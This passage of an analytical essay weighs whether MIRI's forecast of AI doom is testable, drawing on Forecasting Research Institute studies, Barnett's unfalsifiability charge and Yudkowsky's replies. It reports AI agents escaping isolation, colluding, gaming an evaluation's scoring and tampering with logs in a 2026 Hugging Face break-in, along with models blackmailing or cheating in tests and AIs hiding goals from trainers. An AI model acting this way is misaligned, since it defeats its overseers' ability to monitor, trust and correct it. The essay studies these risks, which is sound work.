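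The complaints apply differently to cruxes. People can name a crux without having to invent a number, though they may be mistaken about what would change their minds. A crux can mislead the public, as a number can, if readers hear that the whole case depends on one claim and stop worrying when somebody refutes it. The complaint about structure is strongest here, because it is hard to imagine one belief turning out differently if it follows from a general model that also supports all the others.

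The MIRI writers do publish some numbers, including Soares's 77% in 2021, his figure of more than 90% a year later, and the leadership's "upward of 90%". Their view would be just as definite without them. Anyone who calls doom nearly certain has ruled out 60%, and needs strong enough reasons for doing so. Starting from even odds, reaching 90% takes evidence nine times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, and reaching 99% takes evidence 99 times as likely. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that people who translate a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" should not expect such events to happen one time in a thousand. People who give humanity less than a 10% chance should be just as wary of their own gut feeling.

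### A search for cruxes in 2023

In 2022, FRI ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, estimated risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before the tournament.

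FRI therefore brought together a smaller group for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. FRI chose eleven skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

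The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. A crux was an event, usually one that could happen by 2030, that would change people's estimates. Participants and FRI's staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

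At the start, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the reaction of governments and the public to AI as their reason, and not anything they had heard from the skeptics. (OpenAI had just released GPT-4.)

The groups also cared about different events. In this table, "risk" means the median estimate of existential catastrophe if the event happens. The starting figures were 25% and 0.10%.

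| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in theory | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
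| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The five alignment researchers included Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah. If three of the five became much more hopeful, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic's view wouldn't change. This event would increase the disagreement the most. Each group's most informative question was whether people who reason like its own members would change their minds. The participants probably expected people they trusted to have good evidence for changing their minds, and weren't planning simply to copy them.

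### What the best crux was worth

The best shared crux was the first one in the table. It would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

That pair was a skeptic, alias Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, who put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the evaluators' finding a 15% chance and would barely change the risk estimate either way. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% if it happened and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. The gap between their risk estimates, 22.7 percentage points, would grow to about 30 points if the finding happened and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. If the finding has a 22% chance, a compromise between the pair's forecasts,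 the gap would shrink by about one point on average.

This average can be small even if both people would learn a lot. Yael's present estimate is already the average of the two possible later ones:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%.

The same goes for Blake's. So if the two agreed on the chance of the finding, the average gap afterward would be as large as it is now. The gap shrinks only because the compromise of 22% is below Yael's 31.5%. The 5% therefore measures how much of their disagreement comes from expecting different results from this test, and is a poor guide to how much either would change their forecast after seeing the result. Accepting a theoretical solution to alignment would bring the median concerned participant down from 25% to 2%, but both groups gave it a 5% chance, so by this measure it explains none of the gap.

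There are other reasons to be cautious about the small figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, so the skeptics had little room to expect large changes. The events also had to happen by 2030, while the catastrophe could come as late as 2100. And FRI didn't ask about several events happening together, so nobody can add up the separate effects to see how much all the cruxes would explain.

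Participants' answers about what would change their minds weren't very reliable either. One question was about two disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. With ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%. With about an hour, the median participant said that it would *lower* the risk to 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular new policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet some lowered them during the study because policymakers were paying attention, so people can be honestly mistaken about their own cruxes.

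### Two outlooks

Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the disagreement. In the final survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, each side summarized most of the other's arguments well. However, the skeptics' summary omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival needs many things to go right. The skeptics' list began with the opposite argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Rabuck noticed the same disagreement between Yudkowsky and Patel, and it apparently remained after eight weeks of structured discussion.

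The groups also started from different assumptions. Skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group thought that a more intelligent species often drives others to extinction, and was more willing to trust an argument with several steps. These differences give some support to the pessimists' view that the disagreement is about whole outlooks rather than a few separable claims. They don't favor either outlook, because neither group persuaded the other and the beliefs in a mistaken outlook can support each other as well as those in a correct one.

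One commenter thought that the concerned group might rely on long arguments only because it predicts a break with the past, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another agreed but didn't think this helped the group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter also took an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. That failure counts against the concerned group, but the forecasters earned their records on much easier questions. The average question in one large forecasting contest was open for 214 days, and nobody has shown that people who do well on such questions can forecast the year 2100.

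Part of the disagreement was about specific predictions, namely how soon AI could do terrible harm and whether anyone would survive. The two groups differed much less about whether AI will ever do such harm. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included AI halving the population or making most people miserable.

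Nobody in the study was as pessimistic as MIRI. The highest estimate was 65% at the start and 55% at the end. If people at 20% and 0.12% can't find a crux that explains much of their disagreement, finding one may be even harder for someone at 95%, but the study didn't test this. The numbers may matter less for policy than for the argument. One participant thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

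### What FRI found in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, FRI could check 38 of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. This is some evidence against assuming that AI will change slowly, but the experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree. It also doesn't show whether highly capable AI will be dangerous, which the two sides also dispute.

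FRI now regularly surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. Disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and the other half was each expert's own uncertainty. A single number from each expert would hide that uncertainty, which supports part of the complaint about false precision. But this suggests publishing ranges rather than withholding estimates.

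In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on when AGI would arrive, assuming it comes this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Over the previous nine months, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. These experts include economists and policy researchers, so the agreement doesn't mean that the people who disagreed in 2023 now agree.

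In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The typical expert therefore moves only part of the way to MIRI's view when assuming that AI will soon be extremely capable, even though the survey's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than extinction.

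Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before deaths reached 10%. Soares and Carlsmith had argued over the same question in 2021. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the experts' 10% includes the chance that governments act, whereas MIRI's 90% assumes that they don't.

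## The charge that the view cannot be falsified

The participants in the 2023 study could name events by 2030 that would change their estimates. Critics of MIRI complain that its writers don't name any. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong, and these critics say the pessimistic case fits whatever AI systems do.

Matthew Barnett made this charge in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's announcement of its communications strategy. He put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world pauses AI development. He complained that they rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before doom. If their model supports such sweeping claims about doom, he argued, they should be able to use it to predict earlier events that would help others judge it. He knew of no major prediction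 about AI that MIRI had made in twenty years and that observation had confirmed.

Yudkowsky had answered such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts usually get harder the further ahead they look. Several readers gave him counterexamples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say whether it will still be there in a minute, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Someone playing against the chess engine Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

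These examples show that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. But we can predict the atom's fate because physicists have measured how such atoms decay. Barnett had seen no comparable reason to expect AI to lead to one particular outcome however people develop it. He also questioned the chess comparison, asking whether people and AI would be playing a game that only one side can win, whether all the AIs would act as a single player, and whether they would want to win at all.

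Another reader pointed out that someone who knows the endpoint can usually predict some of what happens before it. A climate forecast for 2100 doesn't predict tomorrow's weather, but it does imply something about the climate in 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then. It is fairer to ask MIRI for some predictions of this kind than to ask it to predict everything. MIRI needn't know who will build superintelligence or when, but a model of how training shapes an AI's goals should yield predictions about the systems that companies are training now.

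### The 2025 essay

Barnett made the charge again in November 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They were responding to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which they thought was the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, so they ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They call a theory without any such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the book to theology and say that even belief in a flat Earth starts from something people observed.

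They first attack MIRI's comparison of training with evolution, which the book illustrates with ice cream and peacocks' tails. They argue that natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They think gradient descent is more like how a person's brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

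A LessWrong user, S.K., replied to the essay line by line and objected that people often break the sexual rules of the culture that raised them. Another defender of the book thought the precision of gradient descent was irrelevant, because many different sets of values fit the same training data. For example, an AI that gives honest answers throughout training may value honesty, or it may value approval and have learned that honesty earns it. Adjusting the network more finely won't distinguish between the two if they lead to the same answers.

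This is a good reply to the claim that you get what you train for, but it only shows that training doesn't determine the result. The book's conclusion requires the result to be deadly almost always. Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want, and that this comparison supports a much more tentative conclusion.

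The second claim that Barnett and colleagues criticize is that AIs have "alien drives". An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of evidence for it, including a model that resorted to blackmail in tests, models that cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts this evidence, while the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice does not. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviors, so the evidence fits "human drives" better. They add that such behavior is rare.

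S.K. gave stranger examples, such as a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it online. S.K. also thought that an AI with human drives would offer little reassurance, since preventing it from going wrong might be as hard as keeping the Germans of the 1930s from becoming Nazis. On the EA Forum, where a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called the word "alien" a red herring because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

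The two sides use the evidence to test the view against different rival theories. Blackmail and cheating are evidence against the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, but they don't favor alien drives over human ones, because a system trained on human writing will probably misbehave in human-looking ways under either theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have some evidence for one part of their case, that developers can't fully control how their AIs turn out. They have much less evidence that the AIs turn out alien.

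The essay's last main objection is to the claim that people get only "one try" at alignment. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others and people can observe and correct problems. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it.

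Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AIs to dragons that people raise as slaves. However slowly the dragons grow, they argued, once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". A defender of the book argued similarly that, however gradual the progress, there will eventually be a first AI that really has the option of taking over. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much people can learn beforehand, which Christiano and Shah had already disputed with Yudkowsky. Patching worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5 partly because every failure was survivable. The record therefore supports Barnett and colleagues on the intermediate stage, but provides less evidence about an AI that behaves well only until it can win.

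### When no single failure seems to count

In his 2024 comment, Barnett tried to write down MIRI's argument himself. In his version, somebody builds a single, unified AGI with long-term values of its own. It quickly improves itself until it can do almost anything. Its values are almost unrelated to the ones its makers tried to instill, so it kills everyone. He expected MIRI to object to the details.

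Someone who used to work at MIRI replied that this was a good enough quick summary but too specific, because many of its claims could be changed, even completely, and the outcome would still be bad. Another reader understood that Soares's own case didn't depend on all four steps, but didn't know what the alternative arguments were. Both replies may be correct, but together they leave Barnett with nothing to test. If he shows that AI improves slowly, he has refuted one version of one step, and the pessimist still has other versions that Barnett hasn't seen.

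The charge that the view cannot be falsified arises from the refusal to split the case into separate premises. Evidence can count against a chain of premises, a set of separate dangers or a single model, though a failed claim affects each differently. The case becomes unfalsifiable only if its defender changes its structure after a claim fails, for instance by calling the claims one connected picture when a critic wants to multiply their probabilities and independent dangers when the critic refutes one.

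One reader of the Mechanize essay was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would have held the same view even if none of their examples of misbehaving AI had existed. The reader concluded that the examples weren't really supporting the theory. If so, it is hard to see why they should persuade anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness tells us little about what it wants, because its makers trained it "over and over and over" to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that by this reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies and we know a lot about why people share food. Yudkowsky and Soares are right on this point, because both theories predict that the AI will act friendly, so its friendliness can't help us choose between them.

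But they can't dismiss all good behavior while counting bad behavior as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of AI use has an 80% chance of producing a shocking incident if AIs have alien drives and a 40% chance if they don't. Someone who starts undecided should become 67% confident of alien drives after an incident. After a year without one, the same person should fall to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 25%.

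The more strongly an incident supports the theory, the more a year without such incidents must count against it. A pessimist who cites "MechaHitler" as evidence therefore accepts that AIs could have behaved well enough to make the theory less likely.

### Whether a forecast of survival is any easier to test

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thinks his views on AGI are similar to MIRI's but less extreme, replied to Barnett in 2024. He argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, in which case the rival is just as untestable. If the forecasts of doom and survival predict the same events until it's too late to act, a critic can still think survival more likely, but needs a reason other than that doom can't be tested.

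He was annoyed by how the argument had developed. In his telling, MIRI used to say that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else denied both. Later, MIRI's critics accepted that AGI was coming, but still denied that it would kill everyone and called that half of MIRI's claim unfalsifiable. Another commenter gave MIRI credit mainly for taking short timelines and the importance of AI seriously, and thought that many of its more specific predictions were likely to be wrong. The commenter compared MIRI to physicists who correctly expected to find the Higgs boson but also expected to find other particles that would explain its mass, which have not been found.

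Someone else argued that a claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. The example was the pair of claims that Jesus will return and that he won't. If he returns tomorrow, the second claim is false. If he doesn't, neither claim has been falsified, and the same is true every day after that. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects a return must give it some small chance of happening tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against it, and over a long enough time that evidence adds up.

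His reply works only for a forecast that gives some chance of doom in the near future. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory that AI will kill everyone within twenty years, with the same chance in each year. After ten years of survival, that confidence should fall to 33%. If the theory instead puts all the danger in the last ten years, because AI will be too weak before then, surviving the first ten should not change that confidence. MIRI's view is closer to the second theory. Its writers expect AI to seem harmless until it can win, and Yudkowsky declines to name a year when it will be able to.

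The book's title is also a bold claim that could be refuted in public. If people build superintelligence and live alongside it for a century, everyone will know that MIRI was wrong. The optimists' view can't be publicly refuted in the same way, because if superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn that the optimists were wrong. This asymmetry favors the pessimists, but testing their claim requires building superintelligence, which may kill us. Critics want to know whether to believe the claim before deciding whether to run that test.

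Kokotajlo still thought the charge was useful for judging people rather than theories. A fortune-teller says only what the customer already expects, whereas a good forecaster looks for disagreements and bets on them. He thought MIRI did better at this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. He also thought that he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

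Barnett's reply to Kokotajlo supports this. When Kokotajlo asked whether his own views were unfalsifiable, Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years and tried to explain his models concretely. So someone can hold much of MIRI's view and state it in a form that one of its strongest critics accepts as testable. This also makes it harder to excuse MIRI by saying that the subject doesn't allow predictions.

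### Events that nobody can rehearse

Some of Barnett's readers argued that the subject does rule out the most important test, because the danger in AI comes largely from things that first happen when it is already too late. Another reader argued that if nobody can describe a way to solve a hard problem, that's strong evidence that we don't yet have a solution. But a problem could kill us before anyone can demonstrate it in a laboratory, so being unable to demonstrate it is only weak evidence that it won't.

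One commenter considered how to test the claim that an AI good enough at maximizing almost any goal people can write down will end up killing everyone. Researchers would like to test it in a simulated world, but in one simple enough to analyze, the claim usually fails for reasons that don't apply to the real world. The simulation may contain no people who can die, or no resources worth taking from them. Or there may be a simple formula for "everyone is dead", so the researcher can add a huge penalty for it to the AI's goal. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for the real world. The claim could therefore be true of the real world even if it is false in every world where we could check it.

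The commenter also gave an example of what would refute the claim. If humanity already had colonies so far away that nothing leaving Earth could reach them, even at the speed of light, physics would prevent any AI built on Earth from killing everyone. The claim therefore has content, though it is difficult to test in our actual situation. The commenter stressed that this argument doesn't support the claim and only shows that its untestability shouldn't be held against it.

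That seems right, and it answers anyone who argues that MIRI must be wrong because nobody can test its forecast. A claim and its denial are equally hard to test, so the difficulty can't make both less likely. But it limits how confident either side can become. If no evidence bears on the question, evidence can't have moved MIRI to 90%, so the confidence must come from arguments or from what MIRI's writers believed at the start. One participant in a related discussion thought it suspicious to hold a claim with high confidence when it can't be tested in practice.

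The same limit applies to Barnett, who based his low starting estimate on the record of earlier technologies. A reader asked him what law implies that technology won't cause doom tomorrow because it hasn't yet. His position is somewhat easier to defend than MIRI's, because an estimate of 10 to 20% is a weaker claim than one of 90%. A critic who is 99.9% sure of survival would need much better arguments to answer the same question.

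Other readers defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. One commenter on the EA Forum said that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about a future AI that thinks better than people do. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce the behavior in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. Such an argument can show that deception is possible, and perhaps a serious risk, but showing that it's nearly certain would take some evidence about how AIs actually turn out.

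Nobody can test the final event in advance, but people can test whether good behavior carries over to new situations, whether AIs hide what they are doing, and whether a correction to one model still works on the next. The results of these separate tests count only if the pessimists say which part of their case depends on each one. Pessimists who reply that the whole case matters more than any of its parts give up the only tests that are safe to run.

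### Yudkowsky and the Ponzi scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered the charge in March 2024, more than a year before the Mechanize essay. In his dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, he imagines a spokesperson for Bernie Bankman, who runs an investment fund. Everyone who withdrew money from the fund after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The spokesperson says a good empiricist will expect the next investors to get the same. An "Epistemologist" suspects a Ponzi scheme, in which Bankman pays old investors with new investors' money.

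The spokesperson calls this suspicion theoretical, because nobody has observed Bankman's dishonesty. The Epistemologist replies that nobody has observed his honesty either. Both are guesses about a hidden cause, and both explain the payments so far. Even "the future will be like the past" is a theory, and to apply it consistently, the spokesperson would have to expect Bankman to keep paying even after a nuclear war. To choose between the two theories about Bankman, people have to use everything else they know, including how hard it is to earn 20% every year.

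The spokesperson then asks whether the fund will collapse within two years. When the Epistemologist can't say, the spokesperson triumphantly calls the theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky answers with two examples. Someone who runs blindly toward a cliff might not be dead in five seconds, but that doesn't make "I will fly" a better theory. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single flip can refute only the second belief. It would be silly to assume that every coin is biased just because that belief is easier to refute.

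So it is convenient when a belief is easy to refute, but that doesn't make the belief true. However, the coin example also helps Barnett. The belief that a coin is fair can't be refuted outright, but evidence can make it unlikely. Someone who starts out 99% sure that the coin is fair, and 1% sure that it always lands heads, should be 91% sure that it always lands heads after seeing ten heads in a row. The two theories can be compared this way because the fair-coin theory assigns a probability to every sequence of flips. Barnett was asking MIRI for predictions of this kind, which needn't be certain.

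The fund also differs from AI in a way that matters to the argument. An investor who suspects a Ponzi scheme can ask for an audit, which would reveal the difference long before the collapse. Yudkowsky's explanation for why people can't simply audit an AI comes near the end of the dialogue, where a character describes five stages:

1. AIs are too simple to consider wiping us out, so their good behavior hides nothing.
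2. AIs sometimes talk about wiping us out, without any deep drive behind it, and companies train them not to say such things.
3. AIs have more coherent goals, but training can still remove some of the goals, or at least the signs of them.
4. AIs are smart enough to hide their goals from their makers and from the training process.
5. AIs calculate that they would win, and kill everyone.

The character calls this "one possible oversimplified version", so it would be wrong to hold Yudkowsky to its details. But it is a prediction about what comes before doom, which is close to what Barnett asked for about two months later. The prediction would be more useful if it ruled out more outcomes. Good behavior fits the first and fourth stages, and bad behavior fits the two in between. If bad behavior never appears, that may be because the companies trained it away. The stages also have no dates or measure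 of ability that an observer could use to tell which one we are in.

However, the second and third stages would not have happened as described if companies stopped punishing AIs for talking about dangerous goals and increasingly capable models still showed no sign of any. An AI too simple to hide a goal ought to reveal it, so testing models of many different abilities this way could produce evidence that a pessimist would have to take seriously.

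Nearly two years after the dialogue came out, a reviewer objected that its villain was unrealistic. The reviewer had found nobody in 2024 who argued that AI would never kill everyone simply because it hadn't so far. Barnett didn't argue this either. He wanted more theory from MIRI, developed far enough to yield new claims. The dialogue ends with the advice to stop arguing about the rules of evidence and "talk it out on the object level". Barnett could agree with that, since he complained that MIRI's claims about AI were too vague for such a discussion.

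### Whether the model has ever lost ground

If many claims follow from one model, finding that one of them is false should lower confidence in the others. In the example, a single failed claim lowered confidence in the rest from 62.5% to 34%. So critics can look for cases where the pessimists were wrong and check whether they then became less confident in their related claims.

The best documented case is the one Ngo raised in 2021, that AI had become powerful without the self-improvement Yudkowsky had stressed in 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he had "shifted a lot" over the deep learning revolution. He thought he had missed the more boring route to powerful AI because he was concentrating on his strongest argument against Hanson. He compared this to a company that worries about how to serve a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers, even though its ideas about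 serving those users may have been perfectly good.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what this meant. Yudkowsky said his argument was correct but about the wrong subject, which he considered very different from being wrong about the right one. Ngo thought the argument itself was wrong because it relied on an unstated premise, that nothing would overtake self-improvement. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had since learned to state such premises aloud. But he kept the original argument that an AI which escapes control will rapidly improve itself, and called it "unfalsified".

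The word is accurate, since no AI had yet been in that situation. It also shows how little the failure had weakened the rest of the view. The surprise was that AI advanced sooner and more easily than the self-improvement story required, which gave Yudkowsky reason to expect danger earlier. He took this more as a lesson about forecasting and as evidence against Hanson's arguments than as evidence against his own picture of intelligence.

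Whether that was fair depends on how strongly his picture had implied that self-improvement would come first. Suppose this was 80% likely on his picture and 50% likely on a rival picture. When self-improvement did not come first, someone who had thought the two pictures equally likely should have lowered their confidence in Yudkowsky's from 50% to 29%. If it was 50% likely on his picture too, their confidence should not have changed. Yudkowsky and Ngo remembered the old claims differently, and nobody had written down the probability in 2008, so neither could show how large the change should have been.

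One reviewer of the 2025 book wrote that the core of Yudkowsky's story had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. In 2006, he assumed that people would design AI by hand, and he expected its values to change drastically as it improved itself. The book argues that AI will have strange values because people grow it by training instead of designing it. A defender answered that the old problem remains, because any AI that rethinks how it thinks may lose its original goals, and that training adds a new one. On this account, Yudkowsky did respond to the evidence, by becoming more pessimistic.

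The defender's account is coherent, and a conclusion can gain a second reason without anything being wrong. But a person who reasons well can't expect every development to point the same way. If deep learning made alignment look harder because nobody understands what happens inside a trained network, a technology whose workings people could read should have made it look easier. The defender half-remembered Yudkowsky saying that deep learning was also a small reason for hope because models now write out some of their reasoning in words, but couldn't find where he said it.

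Someone in the 2024 discussion used the same principle to argue that MIRI's view must have been falsifiable all along. MIRI's writers had become more confident over the years, so they must have seen something that their theory made likelier, and they could have seen the opposite. Another participant replied that people also change their minds by thinking, as when a mathematician proves a theorem without observing anything new. A third, who shared much of MIRI's pessimism, listed what had changed their own mind. Most of it was about other people, namely researchers who kept giving bad reasons for their hopes and proposing plans with visible flaws. From this the participant predicted that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. That is a real prediction, but many optimists would make it too, because they don't think safety requires such a theory.

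### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked on the entire evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

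About 1,200 agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found an illicit way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's full report (August 2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels at once than he had been considering. He said LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events as too on the nose if somebody had posted them as fiction. He isn't part of MIRI, though he shares its conclusion.

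Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reacted differently. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) lists five things she had got very wrong before the investigation. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers. She called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Her mistakes were about what had already happened, so they don't show what she would have predicted a year earlier. But they suggest that an attack on this scale didn't obviously follow from what people who worry about AI already believed.

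Some earlier statements by the pessimists fit the incident well. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares had said that AIs do things "nobody asked for and nobody wanted", and that people were already seeing signs of weird alien drives. Yudkowsky's 2022 list included the claim that AIs meant to check one another would cooperate against us, and hundreds of agents did cooperate in breaking their makers' rules. But these agents came from the same company and were working on the same evaluation, so they had an unusually good reason to help each other. The incident is weaker evidence that AIs with different goals would cooperate.

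The critics can also point to their own earlier predictions. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, as one of the most plausible future risks. They also expected a period in which AIs could resist control in some circumstances, and people would notice and correct the problem. Agents that break into another company's computers to learn how a test is scored fit this description closely. The response fits it too, since people survived, investigated and published what went wrong, and OpenAI announced changes to its training and supervision.

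The break-in seems to confirm something each side had said, so it does little to decide between them. It counts most against a view that neither holds, that AI systems will stay within the limits people set unless someone tells them to do otherwise. The Mechanize essay does not say how serious an incident would have to be to worry its authors more, and Yudkowsky's dialogue does not say what would have made him less worried. Soares had come closest to discussing such a case. He said on the podcast that when an AI tries to escape in a laboratory, "maybe that's worrying, maybe it's not", and added that the AI wasn't close to succeeding. These agents did get out, but he hadn't said what that would mean.

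What happens next could be more informative. Barnett and colleagues expect correction to work, so they should lose confidence if companies respond to each incident and later agents keep finding larger ways around the rules. It is harder to say what should reassure a pessimist. If such incidents become rare, the critics will say that the patches worked, but AIs also stop misbehaving visibly at the start of Yudkowsky's fourth stage. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would need a test that doesn't depend on what an AI chooses to show them, such as reading its goals from inside the network. Both sides would have to accept the test before seeing the result.
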